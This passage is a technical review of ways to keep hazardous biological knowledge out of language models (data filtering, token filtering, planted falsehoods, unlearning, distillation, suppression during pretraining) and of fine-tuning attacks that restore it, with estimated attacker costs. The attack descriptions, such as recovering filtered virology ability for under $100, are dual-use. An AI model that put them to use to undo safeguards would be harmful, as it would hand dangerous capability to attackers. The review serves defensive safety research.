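The fine-tuning is there because a model may hold information that ordinary questions don't bring out. Training it on correct answers pushes it to use whatever information it has, and Roger thinks this takes few examples. If the facts are unrelated, the first 50 answers don't reveal the rest. A model that can't tell the true and planted versions apart would get about 25 of the remaining 50 right by guessing, and would rarely get more than 32. A much higher score would show that the weights still hold information that distinguishes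 the true facts from the planted ones.

Roger expected the models in Wang and colleagues' experiments to fail this test, as models taught false facts had in his earlier work on unlearning. Wang and colleagues also suggest a test of this kind for future work. Slocum and colleagues' probes support Roger's expectation. The probes are simple classifiers added to a model whose weights stay fixed. This is a weaker attack than fine-tuning the whole model, but it still found most of the planted falsehoods.

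An attacker could use the same procedure on an open-weight model. They would need to know a few dozen facts from the hazardous domain, perhaps from a textbook, to train the model to recognise planted claims. They could then have the model judge claims they can't check themselves. If only two answers are possible, rejecting the planted one reveals the correct one. If there are hundreds, as with a temperature or a quantity, the attacker learns much less unless the model can also recognise the correct answer.

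A model can recover the correct answer only if it learned that answer in the first place. Every model in these synthetic document finetuning (SDF) experiments had gone through ordinary pretraining before it saw the false documents, so in many cases it had already learned the truth. A developer who removed the accurate pages before pretraining would leave much less for an attacker to recover.

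## How well does leaving hazardous data out work?

Corrupting hazardous data has to work better than filtering it out. Several teams have measured how well filtering works by training models from scratch with and without data on a particular subject.

### A keyword list, then a classifier

Checking every page of a pretraining corpus with a language model would cost too much, so O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter. The first stage looks for keywords. They used Llama 3.3 70B to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on subjects close to bioweapons, then dropped the terms that were too common in general biology, which left 6,178. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data.

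In tests, the keyword list flagged 98% of the relevant documents, but about half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The second stage therefore checks only the flagged documents, using a classifier, which is a small language model fine-tuned to tell the hazardous domain from ordinary biology. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples for training the classifier were scientific papers, but the web presents the same facts in many other forms, so O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. Generating training examples took about half of the filter's computation, and the whole filter used 0.83% as much computation as training the main model.

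The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. The classifier scores each document from 0 to 1, and they removed everything that scored above 0.0105. This removed 5% of the annealing documents, compared with 2% for a cutoff of 0.5.

### What the filtered models still knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 550 billion tokens, repeating a little of the filtered text to reach that total. For the two filtered models they tested most thoroughly, they filtered the pretraining data with the keyword list alone, removing every document that contained two or more of the terms. They filtered the annealing data with the list alone for one model and with both filtering stages for the other.

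| | Unfiltered | Keyword list throughout | Classifier added in annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining documents removed | 0% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Annealing documents removed | 0% | 9.4% | 5.0% |
| WMDP-Bio, robust questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| WMDP-Bio, options never shown together | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

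Filtering removed about half of the model's lead over chance (25%) on the robust questions, and nearly all of it when the model couldn't compare the options. The remaining lead on the robust questions may therefore come mostly from skill at comparing options, or from ordinary biology knowledge that rules some of them out. A model trained with both filtering stages throughout scored about 35% on the robust questions.

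The filtered models might also have scored badly because the filter had removed exam-style text. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that contained the keywords. Both models gained about two points on the robust questions, so the gap between them stayed about the same and probably reflects missing knowledge.

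General ability hardly changed. The higher average in the last column comes almost entirely from a seven-point rise on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage. The extra multiple-choice training changed the LAMBADA score by eight to ten points, so the rise may have little to do with filtering.

### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 papers about the removed subjects. They went through the papers twice, using 305 million tokens over 10,000 steps. None of the earlier studies they compared had gone beyond 3,000 steps. The data suited the attack unusually well because the developers of WMDP-Bio had written some of the benchmark's questions from papers in the same collection.

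They report that the filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times as well as models protected only after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text. Articles on unrelated subjects can't teach a model virology, but they can disturb whatever is suppressing the virology it already knows. The Wikipedia result is therefore good evidence that the filtered models lacked the hazardous knowledge, rather than having it suppressed.

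In one attack that worked better than expected, O'Brien and colleagues searched for small changes to activations that would make the models answer 32 practice questions correctly. The changes also raised scores on other multiple-choice questions, but not when the options weren't shown together. They suspect the changes gave the models a general trick for multiple-choice tests.

Filtering may only keep specialised knowledge from attackers, not prevent bad behaviour in general. O'Brien and colleagues also tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another team, which had removed toxic and other harmful text from one model's training data. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and it was more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs no precise facts to be abusive or to try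 to comply with a harmful request, so it can pick up the behaviour from a few examples. Laboratory facts, by contrast, appear in few documents and are hard to guess from the rest.

### Choosing a filter by its results

A classifier that does well on test documents can still make a poor filter. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in Anthropic's pretraining data. They tested most of them on documents written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, scored highest, slightly above a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples.

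Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues tried it as a second step after the small model. A model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect the documents in their test were too unlike real web pages. A developer who wants to know whether a filter works may have to train a model on its output, which costs far more than scoring a classifier.

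The small classifier worked better alone. It lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, and Chen and colleagues describe this as a reduction of a third because they measure from the 25% expected from guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33.

The filtered model showed no significant loss in general knowledge, prose or code. But the unfiltered model had a lead of less than nine points to begin with, so the result is weak evidence of how the same filter would affect a model that knows the subject well. Chen and colleagues left resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

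### Removing words instead of pages

A document filter has to delete or keep a whole document, even if only one sentence in it is hazardous. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2's developers trained it on English documents, but it learned some French from phrases scattered through them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous domain and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

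Because labelling tokens by hand would take too long, Rathi and Radford started with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that splits a language model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable theme. They had language models describe each feature and pick out the medical ones, of which there were about 600. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded to it far more strongly than usual. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one medical feature, so all of "insert the catheter" would count as medical, not just "catheter".

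This procedure was too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so they used its labels to train a much smaller classifier. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. They then filtered the medical tokens in one of two ways. *Loss masking* keeps a medical token in the model's context but doesn't train the model to predict it. *Removal* masks the loss too, but also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

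Both methods beat document filtering. For the same loss of medical ability, models with 521 million parameters lost less ability in biology. To compare models of different sizes, Rathi and Radford calculated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as each filtered model did. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model would need about a thirtieth as much computing to match the model trained with document filtering, and a 7,000th as much to match the one trained with token removal. Both kinds of filtering had less effect on smaller models.

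The compute needed for a well-proportioned training run grows roughly with the square of the model's size. By that rule, the document-filtered model was about as capable in medicine as an unfiltered model 5.5 times smaller (√30), with about 330 million parameters. The token-filtered model was equivalent to one 84 times smaller (√7,000), with about 21 million. Rathi and Radford's smallest model had 61 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 seems to come from extending their trend to models smaller than any they trained.

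The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss on science and engineering questions outside biology and medicine. On open-ended health questions, the models trained with token filtering often produced nonsense. Other answers were fluent but false, such as one that linked dry lips to cancer and heart disease. A model can therefore give confident wrong answers simply because it knows too little about a subject, even if nobody has falsified its training data. However, a developer can't choose which errors it makes.

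Filtering can leave a model knowing too little about a subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary requests. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering refused health questions and ordinary requests almost equally often. Token removal was also harder to undo with fine-tuning. At 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed nearly nine times as many medical tokens to reach the unfiltered model's performance after token removal as after document filtering.

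### How accurate does the classifier need to be?

Even Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with the sparse autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. To see what a worse one would do, they randomly reversed some of its decisions. If a classifier has accuracy a and a share r of its decisions is reversed, its new error rate is

1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

Reversing a tenth of the filter's decisions raises its error rate from 11% to about 19%. The first few extra errors weakened the filter most. Each medical token the filter misses is correct text that the model can learn from, so a few misses matter most when the filter is otherwise accurate.

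A developer with a mediocre classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold so that it removes more text. The filter then deletes nearly all the medical tokens along with many harmless ones, but a large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from the remaining text. Rathi and Radford found that this approach gave a better trade-off as models grew, although the heaviest filtering made models worse at everything.

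Errors in the classifier's own training labels did less harm. When Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of its whole sentence or document, the filters were only slightly worse. They also trained a strong token classifier on labels from a much weaker one, and it became more accurate than its labeler, though a document classifier trained the same way did not surpass its own. The token classifier probably benefits from the same averaging that lets networks learn from noisy labels, and here that averaging helps the developer rather than the attacker.

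### Protein models and the $80 attack

Filtering looks much weaker in models that process biological sequences instead of text. A *protein language model* learns by predicting hidden amino acids in the sequences that make up proteins. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations* (2025) pointed out that nobody had fully tested whether filtering protects biological models from attackers who can fine-tune them.

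Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, which published the paper in October. They trained models of the ESM-2 design, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each. Their widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the entries in the database.

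Filtering initially worked as intended. Maiwald and colleagues had the models rank mutations by their effects and compared the rankings with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. At 3 billion parameters, removing all viral proteins lowered the correlation by 0.124 for viral proteins and left it almost unchanged for others. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, as in Rathi and Radford's experiments, and models below 650 million parameters showed no significant loss on this task. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

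Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of data they had removed. The table shows how much computation was needed to match an unfiltered model at filling in missing amino acids in one large group of viral proteins. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, and the costs assume that an H100, a chip widely used for AI, rents for $4 an hour.

| Parameters | Computing to restore the ability | Approximate cost |
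|---|---|---|
| 35 million | Under 0.04 exaFLOPs | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $13–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

The restored models' recovery extended beyond a single task. After further training on laboratory measurements, the restored 3-billion-parameter model predicted the effects of mutations almost exactly as well as an unfiltered model. However, restoring the viral ability made the 650-million-parameter models slightly worse on other proteins.

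The cost of restoring a model rises with its size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. Between the two largest sizes, the cost grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. At that rate, restoring a model with 300 billion parameters would cost about $5,000 to $8,000, which would deter a casual attacker but not a funded group. However, this estimate extrapolates a long way from the data, which came from models of at most 3 billion parameters.

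### Why one team calls filtering durable and another doesn't

O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted fine-tuning and Maiwald and colleagues' models gave way, but the two attacks were about the same size. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the attack on the text models used

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations,

or 13 exaFLOPs. Restoring the largest protein model took 14 to 24. Nobody showed that the text models would have withstood the attack that restored the protein model.

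Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of the attack on the text models costs about $50. They also describe its outcome differently from O'Brien and colleagues, who report resistance for up to 10,000 steps. Maiwald and colleagues write that recovering the lost performance takes up to 10,000 steps. The two groups disagree partly about what to compare filtering with. Filtering lasts far longer than unlearning, which often fails within a few hundred steps, but almost any attacker could afford the computing needed to undo filtering. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a large amount in absolute terms.

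The $50 computing cost excludes the cost of data, which differs between text and proteins. Public databases hold viral protein sequences in a form that a model can train on directly, but good text about a hazardous domain is harder to assemble. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to develop, even though the material was fairly harmless. If an attacker has to pay for the data, filtering a text model's training data may be a much better safeguard than it appears from the computing cost alone. That advantage disappears if someone else has already collected and shared the data.

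Two other differences between the attacks probably made the protein models easier to restore. First, Maiwald and colleagues could draw on all the sequences that had been filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues' attack used 24,453 papers, while their keyword list had removed about 35 million pretraining documents, many of them harmless. Second, Maiwald and colleagues tested the protein models on the same task used in fine-tuning, filling in amino acids, whereas a text model has to answer questions using what it learned from papers.

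When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the 650-million-parameter model got worse mainly on those families, and training on the others did little to make up for it. This supports controlling the data itself, because an attacker who can't get the data for a particular family would have trouble restoring that ability. But the protection isn't complete. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter did not exclude, closed 63% of its original gap in predicting viral mutations. An unfiltered model given the same training also improved and stayed ahead.

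The evidence on larger models is harder to reconcile. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed a smaller fraction of their pretraining tokens to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed a larger fraction. These fractions aren't directly comparable, because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. Pretraining may also be able to do more than filtering alone. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) added steps that suppress medical knowledge, and a filtered model with a billion parameters then took over 20 times as many tokens to restore as it did without them.

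### What developers do now

Many developers already filter their data to some extent. O'Brien and colleagues list Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among those that have mentioned removing harmful content before pretraining. None gave precise details of what they removed, how much there was or how they checked the result. Filtering is also the usual safeguard for biological models. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and the data for ESM3-open excluded a large set of viral proteins.

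The few public results from large models are mixed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that OpenAI's researchers found one version of filtering ineffective when they applied it to gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model. The review suggests that removing a whole scientific field is a more durable safeguard than removing a niche topic.

Excluding a whole field sacrifices more useful ability, especially where attack and defence draw on the same knowledge. *On excluding dangerous information from training*, a forum post, proposed leaving out offensive cybersecurity as well as dangerous biology. A commenter objected that a model ignorant of security would write insecure code, which people would then deploy online without checking. The post's author replied that programmers need to know about common bugs and how to avoid them, but not how to exploit them.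 A filter would have to separate these two kinds of information reliably, but many pages discuss both.

Some developers limit who can use dangerous knowledge rather than keep it out of the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply to use Mythos. Any knowledge of biology that Mythos gives its users must therefore also be in Fable's weights. Anthropic may also filter its training data, but filtering can't explain a difference between two products with the same weights.

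A company can adjust such controls after release. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an earlier version passed queries on some topics to a less capable model, and the company expected this to catch some harmless requests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that two months later the company cut blocked biology requests by about 85% while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. By contrast, a developer who finds that a training-data filter removed too much has to train the model further on the missing text.

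Filtering is most useful once someone else has the weights, because access controls no longer work then. A developer can also combine the two methods. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a version trained further on the removed text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users of a hosted model access to a database of hazardous papers instead, because a filtered model can still use text that appears in its prompt. The developer has to decide what to leave out before pretraining begins, since filtering out more pages later means repeating pretraining. Many researchers have therefore looked for ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model.

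## How much fine-tuning undoes unlearning and suppression?

Unlearning methods fine-tune a finished model on two collections of text. The *forget set* covers the hazardous domain, and the *retain set* covers ordinary subjects that the model should still know afterwards. Training lowers a combined loss,

L = L_forget + α · L_retain,

where α sets how much weight the ordinary subjects get. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

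*Gradient ascent* runs normal training backwards. Its forget loss is the average of log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token, so lowering the loss makes the real text less likely. On a page that gives 180 °C for sponge cakes, "180" becomes less probable, but no other temperature takes its place as the answer. Used alone, gradient ascent soon damages the whole model, so researchers usually combine it with normal training on the retain set, a combination called *gradient difference*.

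*Representation Misdirection for Unlearning* (RMU), the method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP, works on the model's activations. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, write its two losses in roughly this form:

L_forget = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t of the forget set,

L_retain = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the tokens t of the retain set.

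Here h(t) is the model's activation at one chosen layer, h₀(t) is the original model's activation at the same layer, u is a random direction fixed in advance, and c sets the length of the target. On dangerous text, the later layers then receive roughly the same meaningless vector regardless of the topic.

*Circuit breaking*, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, has no fixed target. It turns the activations away from their old direction by lowering

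L_forget = average of max(0, cos(h(t), h₀(t))),

which reaches zero once the new activations are at right angles to the old ones. Its retain loss resembles RMU's.

RMU and circuit breaking corrupt a model's internal representations, whereas Rodriguez proposed corrupting the training data. Both methods also start from a model that has already learned the true facts, and neither gives it false ones to replace them.

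Li and colleagues proposed unlearning mainly for hosted models, and RMU holds up fairly well against attackers who can only send prompts. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods by rewording WMDP-Bio questions in many ways. RMU's scores hardly changed. ELM scored about 30% on the original questions but 57% when irrelevant text came before them, compared with 66.5% for the model before unlearning. Four other methods also resisted the rewording, possibly in part because their models had lost general ability.

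### Restoring facts the attacker doesn't have

Roger had used a similar test on unlearning before he proposed the one for planted facts. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) applied unlearning to sets of unrelated facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts (628 questions) and tested it on the remaining 157. Because the facts were unrelated, any recovery on the 157 had to come from information still in the weights.

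They tested gradient difference, RMU and a third method that trains on wrong answers, mainly with the open-weight model Llama 3 8B. All three lowered accuracy on the removed facts, though the wrong answers lowered it least. Deeb and Roger then measured

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy after retraining) / (original model's accuracy after the same retraining).

For facts learned in pretraining, Deeb and Roger found a recovery rate of at least 88% with every method, including on a version of WMDP from which they had removed overlapping questions. This rate somewhat overstates the recovery, because a model that guesses among four options still scores 25%. If the original model scored 65%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%, so retraining would have restored 80% of the original lead over guessing. When they made RMU so strong that accuracy on other subjects fell to 25%,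 retraining still restored much of the accuracy on the removed facts.

The wrong-answer method is the closest of the three to corrupting data. For each question, it trains the model on one text for every incorrect option. These texts contradict each other, so the method resembles random corruption more than systematic falsification. The correct option is also the only one without a text, which is a clue to the truth. Synthetic document fine-tuning, which uses consistent falsehoods, might do better, but Deeb and Roger did not test it.

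Deeb and Roger did find one kind of fact that unlearning seemed to remove. They fine-tuned models on randomly generated birthdays and then applied the same unlearning methods. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and training on wrong answers, not far above what guessing would give, but it stayed high for RMU. They suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which later training can easily reverse. They tried only one such dataset, but the result suggests that a falsehood planted by fine-tuning may be easier to remove than the truth the model learned in pretraining.

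### Small changes to the weights

Unlearning is easy to reverse partly because it changes the weights so little. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied the effect of compressing an unlearned model by rounding each weight to one of 16 levels, a common step before running a model on cheaper hardware. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest levels are about 0.00084 apart. They calculate that gradient ascent can change a typical weight by only about 0.000002 without harming the model's other abilities, so rounding erases most of the changes. After compression, models unlearned by gradient ascent regained several percentage points on WMDP-Bio without any attack. Their own method makes larger changes to about 3% of the weights, and compression didn't reverse it.

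*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) found that the distance between a model's original and unlearned weights helps predict how well it resists relearning. This fits with a result from Łucki and colleagues, reported in the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026). They restored most of an RMU model's hazardous abilities by fine-tuning it on as few as ten unrelated examples. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model biology, so it must have retained that knowledge after unlearning.

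Some of these recoveries look larger than they are. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, by Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), shows that some tests introduce substantial new information to the model during the attack. The forum post *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports that only 40–47% of the answers recovered on WMDP appeared genuine. The rest came with contradictory reasoning or degenerate text, so accuracy on the four-option questions overstated what the model could explain.

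Newer unlearning methods haven't solved the problem. *BLADE* (August 2026) introduced a method that beat seven others on a combined score for forgetting invented facts and keeping the rest. A single pass of fine-tuning on the removed text still weakened it. Atil and colleagues applied RMU to four open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters. On a score that combines forgetting with general ability, RMU improved one model and barely changed the other three. Unlearning can therefore fail even before anyone attacks it, at least without careful tuning for each model.

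### Copying the model into new weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether perfectly unlearning a capability in a model's outputs would stop fine-tuning from restoring it. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model. Nobody could have predicted this from the models' answers, because the difference was in their weights.

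A network that started from random weights and copied the same predictions learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Lee and colleagues used *distillation*, which trains one model to copy another's predictions, to make unlearning last. A developer first trains a model to unlearn the hazardous domain, then distils it into a fresh network, which copies its behaviour but not the weights that held the hidden knowledge.

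To save computing, the developer can damage the old weights instead of discarding them. If θ is the unlearned model's weights and N is random noise, the new network starts from

θ_new = (1 − a) · θ + a · b · N,

where a sets how much of the old model to erase and b scales the noise. Raising a gives more resistance but requires more distillation. At the strongest settings, this matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computing and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining text.

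The results were weaker on WMDP. With the model Gemma 2 2B, the method slowed relearning but lowered the MMLU score by nearly 5%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

Distillation might also strengthen planted falsehoods. A fresh network trained on the predictions of a model that gives false answers would learn the falsehoods without the older true facts, except where the predictions still reveal them.

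### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Another approach lets the model learn the hazardous domain but keeps the knowledge in one place. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved a small part of each layer of a 254-million-parameter model for biology. They trained it on English Wikipedia with three rules:

- Articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved weights.
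- For a tenth of the other articles, the reserved weights were switched off, so the model learned to work without them.
- The remaining articles trained the whole model normally.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. They then fine-tuned the model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as an unprotected model. This took 92 million biology tokens. A model trained without biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental articles needed 92 million. A model unlearned with RMU needed only 13 million.

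The method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but retained only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about one million. Once the reserved weights had begun to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed those weights too. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

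Training this way took about 5% more compute to reach the same general ability on Wikipedia. It also gives the developer two models from one run, since the version with its reserved weights intact retains its biology knowledge and could go to trusted users.

### Suppressing medicine during pretraining

At best, distillation and reserved weights leave a model about as ignorant as filtering does. Glarou and Jaggi tried to make a model that learns more slowly than an ignorant one. Their method, DETER, adds gradient ascent to pretraining on filtered text. They used medicine as the stand-in for dangerous knowledge, as Rathi and Radford did.

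The researchers ranked the documents in a corpus of educational web pages by medical content and removed the highest-ranked ones until 20% of the tokens were gone. This removed 99% of the medical documents, though more than half of what it removed wasn't medical. They then pretrained models on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one gradient-ascent step on the most medical of the removed documents, at three to five times the ordinary learning rate. These extra steps increased training compute by about 2%.

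The table shows each model's resistance, measured as the number of tokens of medical papers from the PubMed database it had to be fine-tuned on before it predicted other PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model did. It also shows the damage to its biology knowledge, measured as the rise in loss on the correct answers to MMLU's biology questions.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression | Biology loss, filtering alone | Biology loss, with suppression |
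|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13M | 0.17M | 0.39M | +0.49 | +1.01 |
| 224 million | 0.12M | 0.17M | 0.47M | +0.30 | +0.73 |
| 521 million | 0.12M | 0.16M | 1.58M | +0.40 | +0.70 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10M | 0.15M | 2.09M | +0.44 | +0.59 |

Suppression multiplied the fine-tuning needed for recovery by three in the smallest model and by 20 in the largest. Its extra damage to biology shrank over the same range, probably in part because Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression in the largest model. A rise of 0.59 in this loss means that the typical probability of each token in a correct biology answer fell to 55% of the unfiltered model's. Filtering alone reduced it to 64%. For medical answers, suppression reduced it to under 2%.

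The timing of the gradient ascent mattered more than the amount. In the 521-million-parameter model, gradient ascent on the same documents after pretraining increased the fine-tuning needed to recover the capability by only 6% over filtering alone, while suppression during pretraining increased it more than 13-fold. Starting suppression after 60% of pretraining made recovery take slightly more fine-tuning than starting at the beginning, but did more damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

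A model's apparent ignorance before the attack was a poor predictor of its resistance. In the largest model, RMU raised the loss on medical answers more than suppression did, yet its effect disappeared after about a fourteenth as many tokens of fine-tuning. The optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes, keeps running averages of past changes. When pretraining and suppression shared these averages, one small model became vastly worse at medical text than when the averages were separate, but it took almost the same amount of fine-tuning to recover. Sharing the averages also ruined its performance on biology.

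Glarou and Jaggi also compared gradient ascent with six other forget losses. Four of these trained the model to predict something specific in place of the medical text, such as a uniform distribution over all tokens or a weaker model's guesses. Gradient ascent gave the best trade-off between resistance to relearning and general ability. None of the alternatives used false medical statements, so the comparison doesn't rule out that falsification would work better. But it doesn't support the idea that a replacement answer helps a model resist relearning.

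In absolute terms, the recovery costs are tiny. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, undoing suppression in the largest model takes

6 × 1.03 billion × 2.09 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations,

or 0.013 exaFLOPs. At the chip prices Maiwald and colleagues assumed, that is about four cents. Each attack step used 40,960 tokens, so filtering alone held for two or three steps and suppression for about 51. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, and they don't claim that the trend will continue in larger models or apply to truly hazardous knowledge.

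### Why the costs differ so much

Fine-tuning on 0.10 million tokens undid the effect of filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, but O'Brien and colleagues reported that their filtered models still resisted fine-tuning on 305 million tokens. The table compares these two results with Shilov and colleagues' experiment on Wikipedia.

| Subject removed | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | What had to recover | Attack after filtering | Attack after RMU |
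|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1.03 billion | 21 billion | Prediction of PubMed text | 0.10M tokens | 0.15M (RMU added to filtering) |
| Biology | 254 million | 3.7 billion | Prediction of Wikipedia biology articles | 85–92M | 13M (RMU alone) |
| Topics close to bioweapons | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | Answers to WMDP-Bio questions | 305M, the largest attack tried | – |

The target explains much of the gap. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model started close to its target, with a loss on PubMed text only 0.21 above the unfiltered model's. The attacked model got extra training on PubMed, while the unfiltered model, which had trained on educational web pages, did not. The attacked model could therefore make up part of the difference in loss by learning how medical papers are written, without learning much medicine.

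Their question-answering results suggest that this happened. When the filtered 521-million-parameter model reached the target on PubMed text, its loss on medical exam answers was 1.54 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 1.37 before the attack. So the model had learned to predict medical papers but had become no better at answering medical questions. The suppressed model had improved a good deal on the exams by the time it reached the same target, but its loss was still 2.32 above the unfiltered model's.

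Shilov and colleagues' model couldn't take this shortcut, because it had already learned Wikipedia's style from other articles. Biology made up 3.7% of their 3.7-billion-token corpus, or about 137 million tokens. To restore the model fully, the attacker had to supply the equivalent of about two-thirds of that amount. O'Brien and colleagues instead tested whether their models could use facts from scientific papers to answer exam questions.

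The size of each training step also affects how many tokens recovery takes. A single step in Shilov and colleagues' experiment used 260,000 biology tokens, more than twice what Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed for its whole recovery. Glarou and Jaggi also searched for the learning rate that restored each model fastest. An attacker who takes large steps or chooses the wrong learning rate will use more tokens, which will make the protection look stronger.

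Model size probably explains less. As models grew from 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, the fine-tuning needed to undo Glarou and Jaggi's filtering fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.10 million tokens. That trend can't account for a figure 3,000 times higher in a model seven times larger.

Comparing methods by ratios instead of token counts doesn't fully solve the problem. In the Wikipedia experiment, undoing RMU took less data than undoing filtering. In the medical experiment it took more, because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model they had already filtered. Rathi and Radford found that recovery took nearly nine times as much fine-tuning after removing medical tokens as after removing documents. In Glarou and Jaggi's comparison, which used a smaller model and different filters, it took only about twice as much.

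### What a common measure would need

A shared test would have to include attacks that change the weights. *PrivUn* (2026) points out that the standard unlearning benchmarks, including WMDP, only test models against attackers who observe their outputs. The shared test would also have to measure what a model can do with its knowledge, since Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models reached the target on text without improving on exams.

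Feng and colleagues recommend that tests add as little new information as possible and account for the task the model will face. Keeping new information out is right for testing whether knowledge remains in the weights, which is what Deeb and Roger measured. But an attacker with clean data will add as much information as they can. To estimate how much effort that attack would take, researchers have to train the model on new information during the test, then separate what it learned from what it already knew.

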